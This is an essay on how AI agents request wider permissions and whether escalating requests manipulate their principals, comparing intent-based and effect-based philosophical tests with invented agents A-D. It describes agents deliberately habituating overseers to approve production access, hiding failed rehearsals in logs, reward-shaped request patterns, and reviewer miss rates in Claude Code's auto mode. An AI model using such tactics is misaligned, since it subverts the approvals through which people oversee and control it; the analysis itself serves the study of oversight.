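# Intent-based and effect-based tests for manipulative permission requests by AI agents

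## How an AI agent comes to ask for wider permissions, and when the asking is suspect

An AI agent is a system that connects a large language model to software so that the model can use tools as well as write text. For example, it can open files, execute commands, send email or change a website. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) defines agents in much the same way. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it works for, who can grant or refuse it permissions. A permission request is the agent's request to take an action, or a class of actions, that it is not yet allowed to take.

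Most permission requests are routine, such as when an agent asks to install a package it needs and the principal agrees. The principal can agree because the agent gave a good reason, or because of something else, such as a habit of agreeing. Some of these requests look manipulative, and there are two main views of what would make them so. One is based on what the agent was trying to do, and the other on how the request affected the principal's judgment.

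### How agents ask

The simplest mechanism is the one-off prompt. Before the agent writes a file or runs a command, the software shows the user the proposed action and waits for a yes or no. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a typical arrangement on a platform where agents run scientific computing jobs. The agents may read logs and documentation and edit files inside the user's project without asking, but they must ask before submitting a job or writing anywhere else in the user's home directory. An unprompted write there could change the agent's own configuration, including the list of things it may do without asking.

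Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works inside a sandbox, a walled-off part of the computer that usually covers only the current project. An approval policy sets when the agent must stop and ask, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, of which only 720 went beyond the sandbox, though each of those still interrupts whoever has to answer it.

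Standing rules reduce the number of permission requests. A user can tell the software once that every command of a certain form may run, must prompt, or may never run. In Codex, the strictest rule applies when several match, according to OpenAI's *Rules*. The agent may also propose a standing rule while asking to take a single action, and OpenAI advises users to review the suggestion carefully before accepting it, since one click can then approve many more actions than the one that prompted the request. Users also write very broad rules themselves. Trębacz and colleagues found a sizable minority of OpenAI's internal users allowing every command that begins with the word "python", which in practice lets the agent run almost any program. An "ask" rule saves no work, because the user must still decide on each action as it comes up, as *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection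 Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) points out.

With automatic approval, a second model reviews the agent's proposed actions and lets them run or blocks them, so most decisions no longer involve the user. Anthropic made this the default in Claude Code, its coding agent, for new sessions on several paid plans from August 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives as a reason that users were approving 97% of permission prompts, which suggests that many had stopped reading them. The figure is the company's own, and the high approval rate does not by itself show carelessness, because most of those prompts were probably for safe commands.

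Michael and Roesner's July 2026 survey shows how unsettled the design of agent permissions is. They reviewed 21 proposals and systems that let individual users set an agent's permissions, and in May and June they tested five commercial agents: the Claude and ChatGPT chatbots, ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser, and the desktop agents Claude Cowork and Codex. The proposals mostly try to spare the user effort. Five take no instructions about permissions and predict a policy from context, and only three rely on the user to judge actions as they arise. The commercial agents tended to prompt users often, with automatic review as the main alternative. The exception was ChatGPT's agent mode, which had no permission settings and opened Gmail without approval, although ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode required it.

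Some of the controls also did less than they appeared to. With the Claude chatbot set to "Needs approval", Michael and Roesner saw it create an email draft without asking, and reproduced this at least three times. In Claude Cowork, they found no in-app way to permanently withdraw access to a folder, because an old session kept the access when they reopened it. Only six of the 21 proposals clearly let users change or revoke a permission after granting it. A principal who agrees to a request early on may be granting more than they think, and for longer.

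The survey also found that most of the proposals that state what they defend against assume an agent that means no harm but makes mistakes, or one that follows hostile instructions planted in a web page or document. These designs are built to stop bad actions, and they barely address an agent that shapes its requests to win approval.

### From one approval to the next

An escalation is a series of permission requests, each for more than the one before. (Trębacz and colleagues use the word for a single request to leave the sandbox.) The foot-in-the-door effect, which psychologists have studied in people since the 1960s, is the tendency to agree to a large request more often after agreeing to a small one.

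Asking for wider permissions in steps is not suspicious in itself. A sensible employer extends a new hire's access the same way, and the steps follow the order in which people are comfortable granting access. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 98.1% said they were more likely to grant read-only access than other kinds, and 76.6% said they checked requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully. Some interviewees would not grant access to production, the live system that customers use. An agent that seeks production access will therefore get the early permissions easily, whether or not it is scheming.

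Trębacz and colleagues note that developers optimise the main agent to complete the user's task, and that this creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as another obstacle. They give this as a reason for having a separate model make the approval decision.

Later requests in a series can become easier to grant for two reasons. One is earned trust, where people are willing to grant more because the agent's record is good evidence that it will use the permission well. The other is manufactured precedent, where past approvals make the next one more likely without being good evidence that it is warranted. Manufactured precedent doesn't have to be deliberate, since it can build up from haste and habit.

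In practice, users' trust and fatigue grow together. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 57.0% of respondents said they were more likely to grant a permission when experience or reputation led them to trust the tool or its vendor, while 33.6% said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. Both groups will approve more requests in month three than in month one. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a stable preference, since it may reflect fatigue.

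A little arithmetic helps to separate them. Let G be the claim that the agent would use a new permission well, and E the evidence so far. By Bayes' rule, the odds on G after seeing E are the odds before, multiplied by

P(E | G) / P(E | not G).

Suppose, with invented figures, that a hurried principal approves 98% of a sound agent's requests and 96% of an unsound agent's. Ten approvals in a row then multiply the odds that the agent is sound by only (0.98/0.96)¹⁰, or about 1.2, because an unsound agent would probably have received them too. Checked results are much stronger evidence. If each finished piece of work holds up 99% of the time when the agent is sound and 80% of the time when it is not, ten successes multiply the odds by (0.99/0.80)¹⁰, or about 8.4. Both calculations treat the ten cases as independent, which overstates the evidence if all ten were easy in the same way. Ten sound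 edits to a test page are decent evidence that an eleventh will be sound, but much weaker evidence that the agent can handle a live payment system.

Software, like a tired person, can approve actions it should block. Claude Code's automatic reviewer missed 17% of a small set of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that in most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. Sometimes it relied on an earlier approval of a similar action, although Anthropic notes that "one approval isn't a pattern". The company also withholds the agent's own prose from the reviewer, partly so that the agent cannot argue that the user had implicitly agreed earlier. By contrast, two of the proposals in Michael and Roesner's survey turn the user's past decisions into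 policy and give the user no way to prevent or undo the change.

### Four agents with the same messages

In an invented example, a company uses a coding agent to work on its website, with one engineer as the agent's principal. Over three weeks, the agent asks first to read the error logs, then to write to a test branch (a copy of the code that no customer sees), and then to merge routine updates into the main code without asking each time. At the end of the third week, it asks to deploy to production. Each request names the permission and links to a log of the agent's work so far.

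In a real product, some of these steps might pass without a prompt. Anthropic's documentation says that, by default, Claude Code's automatic mode generally allows reading files in the project and pushing to an ordinary branch, while the reviewer blocks production deployments and merges that no human has approved. The user can lift many such blocks by naming the specific action, and the approval covers only that action unless the user makes it a standing one. So the requests with the most at stake are the most likely to reach a person.

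Now suppose that four different agents, each with its own principal, send these same messages, word for word.

Agent A planned the series of requests, starting with small ones so that its principal would be used to agreeing by the time the last one arrived. The plan worked, and the principal approved the deployment without opening the log, which contained nothing to justify it.

Agent B had the same plan, but its principal stopped at the last request, read the log, considered what could go wrong in production, and made the decision the evidence supported. Whether the principal granted or refused the request does not matter here.

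Agent C's developers had trained it with a reward for approvals. Series of requests that began small and grew had earned more approvals, so training favoured that pattern even though the agent had no plan. The principal approved the deployment out of habit, based on a log with as little in it as agent A's.

Agent D had no plan either. The principal approved the agent's request because its log showed careful work, including rehearsed deployments that the principal had checked.

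Something close to Agent C has happened in practice. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its coding model Composer on the reactions of real users and can ship a new version as often as every five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, report that Composer began to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it could not be penalized for code it did not write. Cursor noticed in its monitoring that the rate of edits was falling, and changed the reward. Composer was asking for clarification rather than permission, and Cursor was not rewarding approvals directly. But the episode shows that training on users' responses can change when a coding agent stops to ask, even though no developer wanted the change.

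Each of the two views of manipulation gives a test. Under the intent test, a request is manipulative if the agent aimed to get approval by means other than good reasons to approve. Under the effect test, a request is manipulative if it moves the principal's decision away from the one they would make on the same evidence when thinking clearly.

| Agent | Did it plan to win approval through habit? | How the principal decided | Intent test | Effect test |
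|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | From habit | Manipulative | Manipulative |
| B | Yes | On the merits | Manipulative | Not manipulative |
| C | No | From habit | Not manipulative | Manipulative |
| D | No | On a good record | Not manipulative | Not manipulative |

The tests give the same verdict on A and D. They give different verdicts on B, which tried to exploit its principal's habits and failed, and on C, whose principal made a bad decision that no one had planned. Since all four agents sent the same messages, reading the requests cannot settle either case. Judging B by the intent test requires evidence of the agent's plan, and judging C by the effect test requires evidence of what its principal would have decided after reading the log properly.

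## The intent test: manipulation depends on what the agent was trying to do

By the intent test, agent B's request was manipulative even though its plan failed. Philosophers developed the ideas behind this test to describe people, such as swindlers, advertisers, sulking friends and Iago in Shakespeare's *Othello*. Applying them to software assumes that an AI agent can have aims. That assumption is controversial, but the case for the test is easier to follow if we accept it.

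### Five definitions

Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, begins with eight cases that look very different. In one, a swindler poses as a police officer to get at a woman's savings. In another, a man sulks until his friend gives in. In a third, the psychologist B. F. Skinner's students supposedly paid attention to him only when he stepped towards the door, until he was lecturing from the hallway.

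According to Noggle, these people all try to lead someone astray by working on that person's beliefs, desires or emotions, each of which has its own norms. A belief should be true, and people should attend to it only when it is relevant. A desire should match what the person believes they have most reason to do. An emotion should suit the situation and draw attention to what matters in it. Acting manipulatively means trying to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of these norms, or fall further short than they already do.

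So an agent can manipulate its principal without writing anything false. It might bury one failed rehearsal of the deployment in hundreds of pages of true but irrelevant log entries, or leave the failure out. It might also play on its principal's emotions. Noggle describes a man, Jack, who reminds his partner Jill that her employer may lay people off, to bully her into spending the holidays with his family. An agent would be doing much the same if it brought up last year's outage in an unrelated request to make its principal anxious enough to agree. The Skinner story comes closest to agent A. The students gave Skinner no reason to move towards the door, and agent A's early requests gave its principal no reason to approve a deployment, but in both cases a series of small steps produced the behaviour.

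The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), which Noggle wrote and revised in 2026, quotes several other definitions based on intention. Claudia Mills, in *Politics and Manipulation* (1995), describes a manipulator as someone who knowingly offers bad reasons disguised as good ones. The manipulator treats reasons as "causal levers", so a bad reason is as useful as a good one if it works. Her definition fits an agent that reminds its principal of ten past approvals when it knows that nobody read the requests. It fits agent A less well, because agent A relied on the habit and never argued from its past approvals. Noggle similarly objects that Mills's definition leaves out people who manipulate without trying to persuade anyone of anything.

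*Technology, Autonomy, and Manipulation* (Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as imposing a hidden influence, one that the other person isn't consciously aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. Cardiff University's *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories* (2024) classes this as an intention-based theory. Agent A's principal saw every message but probably did not notice the effect of their order. Whether the principal could easily have noticed is arguable, since they could have looked back over their approvals at any time.

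Moti Gorin's *Paternalistic Manipulation* (2018) defines manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons, even if it leaves the other person's reasoning intact. *Online manipulation* (Jongepier and Klenk, 2022) retells an earlier example of Gorin's, in which a politician learns that voters care about the environment, gives them good arguments for protecting it, and wins office without caring about the environment. This example is a problem for Noggle because the voters end up with reasonable beliefs and the politician never intended them to have unreasonable ones. A permission request could work the same way if an agent gives its principal good reasons only because they happen to persuade that principal. That request isn't manipulative under the intent test as defined here, because the agent seeks approval by giving good reasons. Anyone who finds this too lenient has grounds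 to consider whether the agent cared about the reasons, as well as what it was trying to do.

Massimo Renzo, in *Why Manipulation Is Wrong* (2025), holds that a manipulator intentionally interferes with a person's efforts to respond to their reasons, so that the person either fails to do what they have reason to do or does it for the wrong reason. On his view, the manipulator needs the person's ability to reason and uses it against them. Agent A relied on its principal's sensible practice of spending less time checking work that has gone well before. If agent A would in fact have handled the deployment well, its principal would have made the right decision for the wrong reason, out of habit, and on Renzo's definition agent A would still have manipulated them.

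The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that definitions like Gorin's and Renzo's are hard to assess until it is clear whether they mean all the reasons that exist or only those the person could know about. The difference matters if, for example, the production system has a fault that neither the agent nor the principal has discovered. The principal then has a reason to refuse but no way of knowing it. For the intent test, only reasons the agent knows about can matter, because an agent can't be trying to distract its principal from a fault it doesn't know about.

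### Wanting permission is not the problem

Every permission request is an attempt to get a yes, so wanting one can't be what makes a request manipulative. Wanting trust isn't suspicious either. A new employee who works carefully during a probation period, partly to get a permanent job, is giving the employer the evidence it needs. What matters is whether the agent aims to get approval by a route that gives the principal no good reason to approve. The same behaviour can come from either kind of aim:

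| What the agent does | Innocent aim | Manipulative aim |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for small permissions first | To let the principal check its work while mistakes are cheap | To get the principal used to agreeing |
| Sends a long log | To give the principal the full record | To hide a failed rehearsal among routine entries |
| Mentions a deadline | To tell the principal when a delay would start to cost money | To make the principal decide before reading |
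| Takes on many easy tasks | To get them done | To build a record that looks like evidence about harder ones |

Noggle concludes that no list of techniques can define manipulation. A therapist may use conditioning to make a patient's desires match what the patient believes is best. Someone may describe starving children vividly so that a listener gives their suffering the weight it deserves. He argues that neither is manipulating anyone, although a manipulator could use the same methods. If he is right, a rule that flags every escalation will catch honest agents along with dishonest ones.

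An agent may also have mixed aims. It might start with small requests both to give the principal evidence and to make agreeing easier. One way to sort out such cases is to consider whether the agent would have followed the same plan with a principal who read every log closely. If so, it wasn't relying on the principal's habit of agreeing. In *Manipulation in Politics and Public Policy* (2024), Dowding and Oprea propose a "hypothetical disclosure test" for measuring how manipulative an influence is. For a permission request, a similar test might involve judging whether the principal would still approve if the agent explained its whole plan. Agent D could explain its rehearsals without losing approval. Agent A would have to say that it had asked for small things first to get its principal used to agreeing, and the principal would probably then check the log.

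Noggle judges manipulation by the influencer's own idea of a good reason, rather than by an objective standard or that of the person being influenced. He wants manipulation to parallel lying. Someone who asserts what they don't believe is lying even if it turns out to be true, and someone who tries to lead another person astray is acting manipulatively even if they are mistaken about what would do so. He also thinks it makes little sense to forbid people to do something if they can't tell when they are doing it. This second reason applies to AI agents only if they can tell what they are trying to do.

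Under Noggle's standard, honest mistakes aren't manipulation. An agent may sincerely believe that ten good edits to a test page show it can handle a live payment system. The agent is wrong, but it isn't manipulating its principal by offering the edits as a reason. Noggle accepts the same result for a sincere advertiser, and for a child who sulks because it believes it deserves more attention. Both may deserve other criticism, and the overconfident agent would still be a bad choice for production access. Some philosophers, including Jason Hanna, prefer an objective standard, under which sincerity would be less of an excuse.

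A case from Breakey (2023) shows what a principal could lose under the influencer's standard. Anna gives Bob accurate, relevant reasons for a conclusion she believes, but deliberately leaves out certain facts because she thinks they would mislead him. Breakey argues that this is manipulation. An agent might do the same by leaving an alarming warning out of its summary because it considers the warning harmless. By Noggle's definition this is probably not manipulation, since the agent is trying to bring its principal closer to the truth. But the agent has still taken away the principal's chance to decide whether the warning is harmless, which is a large part of the principal's job.

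### Why intention might matter

Much influence is accidental. An agent's requests have to arrive at some time and in some order, and a principal who is tired at the end of the day will check them less carefully. As Cardiff University explains, scholars who emphasise intention want to separate purposeful influence from accidents like these. Jongepier and Klenk add that a bad outcome alone can't identify manipulation, since people can arrive at the same outcome in many ways. They also cite the philosopher Marcia Baron, who imagines someone apologising for manipulating a friend and adding that they didn't mean to do it or realise they were doing it. The apology sounds strange, which suggests that people ordinarily think of manipulation as intentional.

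Agent A had to make its requests in some order, but it could still do wrong by choosing a particular one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about nudges, which are deliberate, subtle influences on how people choose. Passengers in a crowded subway car can't help bumping into each other, but that doesn't excuse a man who deliberately bumps a rival out of the door to make him late for a job interview.

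The parallel with lying also explains why a failed attempt counts, since a lie is still a lie when nobody believes it. Noggle therefore starts from acting manipulatively, and treats the attempt itself as an affront to the other person as a rational and moral being. Agent B did everything that agent A did, and it would be odd to think better of it because its principal happened to have a free half hour. B is a harder case under some other intention-based definitions. Susser and colleagues define manipulation as influence and Renzo defines it as interference, so they could say that B only attempted it. The disagreement about B is therefore partly verbal, because B acted manipulatively but didn't succeed in manipulating anyone.

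The intent test also avoids blaming a good agent for its principal's carelessness. Suppose agent D works well for six months and its principal gradually stops reading the logs. One day the principal approves a request that they would have refused after reading the log. If that made agent D's request manipulative, an agent with a better record would be more likely to be judged manipulative. This defence fails if the agent notices that its principal has stopped reading and picks that moment to ask for production access, because it is then exploiting the carelessness.

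Finally, an agent's aims are evidence about what it will do with the next permission. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a principal puts the odds at 9 to 1 that an agent would use production access well. The principal then learns that the agent planned to get this access through habit. If 2% of sound agents and 40% of unsound ones would make such a plan, the discovery multiplies the odds by 0.02/0.40, or 0.05. They fall to 0.45 to 1, a probability of about 31%. The calculation is the same for agents A and B, because both had the plan. The success of agent A's plan is mostly evidence about its principal.

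The strength of this evidence depends on the gap between the two percentages. A sound agent might make the same plan because it is confident of doing a good job and thinks its principal is too cautious. If sound agents often did that, the discovery would be much weaker evidence. The argument also assumes that an agent's aims carry over from one request to the next.

### Does the intention have to be hidden?

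Agent A kept its plan to itself, and some philosophers think manipulation always involves something like this. Radim Belohrad, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, claims that manipulators always project intentions that differ from their real ones. Whitfield (2020), in *On the concept of political manipulation*, says manipulation requires methods that obscure the manipulator's intentions and make them deniable. He mentions a lobbying organisation that prints marketing material to look like utility bills. An agent could do something similar by making a request for production access look like another routine merge.

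But people also manipulate each other openly. A teenager who nags for a new phone makes no secret of wanting one, and the target of a guilt trip often knows what the other person wants. Jongepier and Klenk note that people can recognize a guilt trip and still feel guilty and act on the guilt. An AI agent could be just as open. After being refused production access, it might ask again every hour with no new evidence, or write that the launch will fail and the engineer will be to blame.

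Defenders of the hidden-intent requirement can reply that open pressure is really coercion, or that the manipulator only has to intend the influence to stay hidden, even if it is noticed. Whitfield's version requires only that the manipulator could plausibly deny their intentions. None of these replies deals well with the agent that asks every hour. Coercion seems too strong a word for a prompt that the engineer can close, and the agent neither hides what it wants nor could plausibly deny it.

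The intent test works better without the requirement of concealment. The agent that asks every hour is trying to get approval by wearing its principal down. Tiredness is no reason to approve a deployment, whether or not the agent is open about what it is doing. If the agent came back with a new successful rehearsal instead, asking again would be reasonable. Concealment still makes a practical difference, because a principal who can see the pressure can mute the agent or change its settings, while agent A's principal had no such warning.

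### Agent C and its developers

The intent test is easy to apply to agents A, B and D. Agent D may have wanted the deployment and its principal's trust, but it had no plan to get them except through its work, and an honest error in its log wouldn't have changed that. Agent C is a harder case because it also passes the test.

This is hard to accept for agent C's principal, who was misled just as agent A's was. Cardiff University raises the same difficulty with automated A/B tests, in which software shows different versions of a website to different users and adopts the one that works best. A designer who only wants a "good" website can end up with one that exploits its users. Many people would call the result manipulative, although nobody had the intention the theory requires.

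Defenders of the intent test can reply that the fault may lie with agent C's developers. If the developers knew that rewarding approvals would teach the agent to exploit habits, and wanted this, they manipulated the principal, using agent C as their tool. If they never thought about it, then by the strict test they didn't manipulate anyone either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a looser version, under which an algorithm is manipulative if its designer took too little care to prevent such behavior. This version replaces the aim with carelessness, which would suit philosophers such as Baron and Kate Manne, who think people can manipulate recklessly or unknowingly.

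Or the developers may have taken reasonable care and been unable to foresee the problem. A defender of the test would then have to say that nobody manipulated the principal, but could add that an influence can be wrong without being manipulative, as Noggle says of people who sincerely spread harmful beliefs. Agent C's training would still need fixing. Some philosophers offer a compromise in wording. Jessica Pepp and colleagues say that technologies can manipulate in a looser sense, and Sven Nyholm calls such influences "manipulation-like".

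Tracing the fault to the developers helps a company decide whom to hold responsible, but it helps agent C's principal much less when the next request arrives. The principal needs to know that this agent tends to get approvals without giving good reasons for them, whatever its developers intended.

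## The effect test: manipulation depends on what happened to the principal's judgment

Agent C's requests don't qualify as manipulation under the intent test, because there was no plan behind them. They still qualify under the effect test, because the series of requests kept the principal from refusing a deployment they would probably have refused after reading the log with a clear head.

### Tarsney's definition

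The philosopher Christian Tarsney develops a version of this view for AI in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (2024). Tarsney calls a statement manipulative with respect to a choice if it "tends to move its addressee's behavior" in that choice further from the behaviour that the addressee "would endorse under semi-ideal conditions". A statement can be any stretch of language that an AI system produces, so three weeks of permission requests could count as one. Because the definition refers to a particular choice, the same message can be manipulative with respect to one choice but not another. Agent A's opening request probably didn't distort the decision about the error logs, but it helped to distort the decision about production.

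People are in semi-ideal conditions when they have all the available information relevant to a choice and enough time to think it through, given its difficulty. Tarsney deliberately keeps these conditions modest, so people in them may still lack relevant facts, misread the information they have, or reason badly about it. A researcher can approximate these conditions by giving a real engineer the full record and an afternoon to study it, but can't find out what an all-knowing, perfectly rational engineer would do.

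The standard is what well-informed people would endorse for their actual, less informed selves, which can differ from what they would do when well informed. An engineer who already knows what is in the log has no reason to open it, but would still want their busy self, who hasn't read it, to open it before approving a deployment.

Tarsney uses "available" to mean available to humanity, for example on the public internet. That definition works for political messages but not for a company's private deployment logs. For permission requests, a natural substitute is the full record of the agent's work, including anything the agent left out of its summary. Otherwise an agent could pass the test by hiding a failed rehearsal, because its principal would have decided sensibly on the evidence they saw.

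Tarsney means this standard to be stricter than the ones people apply to each other. People tolerate a good deal of mild misleading, such as a lawyer professing confidence in a client's innocence, or a carmaker advertising a safety award without mentioning that a competitor won one from a more credible organisation. Tarsney thinks the harm stays manageable because people expect this behaviour, allow for it, and are roughly equal in intelligence. AI systems can produce far more misleading material, and may learn to mislead very effectively without saying anything false. People may also come to rely on them without thinking. Tarsney, for example, trusts his navigation app so blindly that it could easily route him past particular billboards.

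The point about reliance applies most directly to permissions, since an engineer who works with a coding agent all day relies heavily on the agent's account of its work. The point about quantity may also apply, even though agent C sends its principal only a handful of requests, because its developers may have sold the same agent, with the same habits, to thousands of other companies.

### Whose standard of good judgment?

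Noggle's version of the intent test relies on the influencer's own idea of a good reason. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, tests this with an invented character, Egon, who sincerely believes that other people's beliefs and feelings are in their ideal state when they serve his interests. By Noggle's standard, Egon can lie and flatter without manipulating anyone, because he never leads people away from what he considers ideal for them. Werner points out that the less influencers care about other people, the harder it is for this standard to count them as manipulative. A coding agent trained hard to finish tasks could be a mild version of Egon if it has learned to treat quick approval as the correct response to its requests.

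Jason Hanna avoids this problem by judging the fault objectively. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his 2015 suggestion that at least some manipulation is the intentional use of nonrational means that affect the target's deliberation for the worse. The influencer's opinion of what counts as worse doesn't matter. But Hanna requires the influencer to use those means intentionally, so his definition wouldn't settle the case of agent C. His contribution to the effect test is the idea of looking for the fault in the target's reasoning.

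In 2014, Anne Barnhill defined manipulation as directly influencing someone's beliefs, desires or emotions so that they fall short of the ideals for those states, in ways that are typically against the person's self-interest or likely to be against it in the present context. Her definition, which also appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia, doesn't mention intention.

Barnhill explains the condition with invented stories about George W. Bush in *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, an earlier draft that did require intention. In one, Dick Cheney gets Bush to approve an invasion by flattering his image of himself as a tough cowboy. In another, Karl Rove tells Bush that looking tough will get him re-elected. Bush falls short of an ideal both times, since nobody should invade a country to help their own career, but Barnhill thinks only Cheney manipulates him. The word "typically"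 allows for cases like a nurse who flirts with a stubborn patient until he takes his heart medicine, which Barnhill counts as manipulation even though the medicine is good for him.

Approving deployments without reading the log is typically against a principal's interests, even when the deployment goes well. The condition works less well when the person approving acts on someone else's behalf. Suppose an agent tells an engineer that deploying tonight will look good in her performance review. This appeals to her self-interest, much as Rove appealed to Bush's, so it might not be manipulation on Barnhill's view. But it is a poor reason for her company to let the agent into production. If the company is the principal, the condition should be applied to the company's interests instead of the engineer's.

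Barnhill's draft also describes a "contextual weakness", a disposition that normally serves someone well but harms them in a particular situation. In her example, a member of Congress overwhelms listeners with unfamiliar programmes and acronyms and then holds up one alarming chart. The listeners' habit of looking for a simple interpretation now works against them. Similarly, checking a proven agent less closely becomes a weakness when a run of trivial requests leads up to one that isn't.

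Like Hanna, Tarsney refuses to rely on the influencer's view, but his standard is the addressee's own considered judgment rather than an objective one. He worries that software designed to produce objectively justified decisions might deceive people for their own good, for example by concealing evidence about vaccine side effects so that they correctly believe vaccines are generally safe. Breakey's example raises the same worry about an agent that leaves out an alarming warning because it considers the warning harmless. If the principal would have refused after seeing the warning and everything else in the record, the omission is manipulative by Tarsney's definition, even if the refusal is overcautious. The effect test as defined here follows Tarsney on this point, which seems right for permissions because it is up to a company how much risk to take with its own systems.

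### What approval is for

The main argument for the effect test is that the principal's consent needs protecting. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation undermines consent. It mentions some evidence that patients are more likely to choose an operation if told it has a 90% survival rate than if told it has a 10% fatality rate. A patient who agrees only because of the wording has given doubtful consent. The consent is just as doubtful if nobody chose the wording and the hospital has used the same leaflet for years.

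A company shows an engineer a permission prompt so that someone will weigh the evidence before the agent acts. If the engineer approves out of habit, nobody has weighed it, whatever caused the habit. The philosopher Sarah Buss argues that manipulation generally leaves people able to make their own choices, and agent C's principal could have opened the log. That may be a good reason to hold the principal partly responsible, but the approval still isn't evidence that anyone checked the deployment.

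The effect test also has the advantage of needing no theory of machine minds. Tarsney expects people to keep disagreeing about whether AI systems have beliefs and intentions, and thinks it would be hard to identify a particular system's intentions even if they agreed. He argues that a system able to persuade its operators to connect it to other computers is dangerous regardless of what is going on "inside its head". Under the effect test, investigators study the judgment of the people who approve the requests, which is difficult to measure but undisputed in its existence.

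The effect test also catches patterns that training produced and nobody planned. Cursor's coding model learned to ask more clarifying questions because its reward favoured them, and a model could learn to space out its permission requests in the same way. In everyday language, people can be manipulative without much of a plan. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, it would be odd to deny that young children can act manipulatively, even though they may lack the complicated intentions that some theories require. Many people would probably dislike the view that manipulation needs no state of mind at all, according to the same source. They could reserve the word "manipulative" for agent A and still accept that agent C's requests do the same damage.

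### Earned trust and distortion

For a series of permission requests, a simple formula expresses the effect test:

distortion = P(approve after the series) − P(approve on the same evidence, considered afresh)

P is the share of similar principals who would approve. "The same evidence" means the full record of the agent's work, and "considered afresh" means with enough time and without a run of small approvals beforehand. The formula adapts a comparison that Tarsney proposes for AI systems in general. Tarsney compares what people choose initially, what they choose after seeing the system's output, and what they endorse in the best available approximation of semi-ideal conditions.

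Suppose a company puts the same request for production access to three large groups of similar engineers. The first group sees no record of the agent's work, and 30% approve. The second group reads a neutral summary of the record and takes its time, and 50% approve. The third group gets the request at the end of the agent's three-week series, and 60% approve. The series has raised approval by 30 points. The record justifies 20 of them, which are earned trust, and the other 10 are distortion. If everyone who would approve after reading the summary would also approve after the series, one in six of the engineers who approved after the series would not have done so had they read the summary instead.

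The size of the rise in the approval rate is a poor guide to how much the principal's judgment was distorted. The table below continues the invented example, changing only the agent's record and the resulting approval rates.

| What the record shows | Asked cold | After a neutral summary | After the series | Earned trust | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, relevant work | 30% | 50% | 60% | 20 points | 10 points |
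| Nothing relevant to production | 30% | 30% | 60% | 0 points | 30 points |
| Two failed rehearsals | 30% | 15% | 40% | −15 points | 25 points |

With the failed rehearsals, approval rises by only 10 points, the smallest rise in the table, but the engineers should have become more reluctant, and the series has hidden this. The formula can also give a negative result, for example if an agent with a good record asks so often that annoyed engineers turn it down. A result of 10 points might be the net effect of pushing 15% of engineers into a bad approval and 5% into a bad refusal, so the result can be small even when many engineers judge badly.

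The formula is stricter than Tarsney's definition. In discussing beliefs, he says that a statement that pushes someone too far in the right direction is misleading only if it leaves them further from their considered view than they were at the start. By that measure, the series in the original example did more good than harm, because the engineers began 20 points below their considered approval rate and ended 10 points above it. It would count as manipulative only if it pushed approval above 70%. Tarsney compares the AI system's statement with no statement at all, which is reasonable for deciding whether people would be better off not hearing from the system. But a company choosing how its agents should ask for permission can also make them send the neutral summary, and compared with that, the extra 10 points are a harm with no offsetting benefit.

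### When the principal happens to be careful

If only actual effects count, agent A is guilty of manipulation and agent B is not, merely because B's principal read the log. Philosophers call this moral luck, where people's guilt seems to depend on things outside their control. If two equally drunk drivers set off home and one hits a pedestrian who steps into the road, most people will blame that driver far more. Critics of the effect test can say that an agent's guilt shouldn't depend on how careful its principal is.

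One reply is that the test isn't meant to measure guilt. According to Werner, Hanna argues that manipulation need not imply culpability. Tarsney also treats an AI system's blameworthiness as a separate question. Even Noggle suggested in 2018 that the influencer's own standards should settle whether someone is guilty of acting manipulatively. He added that objective standards might be better for public policy questions, such as whether health workers may use nudges. Werner objects that this gives "manipulation" two meanings with no clear link between them.

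Barnhill calls manipulation "a success term", so on her view agent B only attempted it. But B's principal still has an agent that tried.

A better reply is to judge requests by their likely effects instead of their actual ones. Tarsney's definition already does this, since it covers statements that *tend* to move people away from their considered choices. Suppose 60% of principals skim requests and 40% read the log closely. A series like agent A's, with little support in the log, raises skimmers' approval rate to 25 points above what it would be on careful consideration and has no effect on close readers. The average distortion is then 0.6 × 25, or 15 points. If agent B's log was as thin as agent A's, the average is also 15 points for B, even though B's principal read closely. It is the same for agent C. Agent D's log supports the deployment, so habit and good judgment mostly lead to the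 same decision, and the distortion is small.

This version separates agent D from the others without evidence about the agents' plans. But it requires deciding which principals to average over. For example, an agent that asks for production access only on Friday evenings should be judged by its effect on people on Friday evenings.

A test based on likely effects still misses an agent that tries to deceive but has no chance of succeeding. For example, an agent might plan to hide a failed rehearsal but mistakenly put it at the top of the summary. Its request has no tendency to mislead anyone, so it passes the test. A defender of the effect test has to accept this, though they can still treat the plan as a warning sign. Tarsney grants that a system that intends to deceive may mislead people in a wider range of circumstances than one that doesn't.

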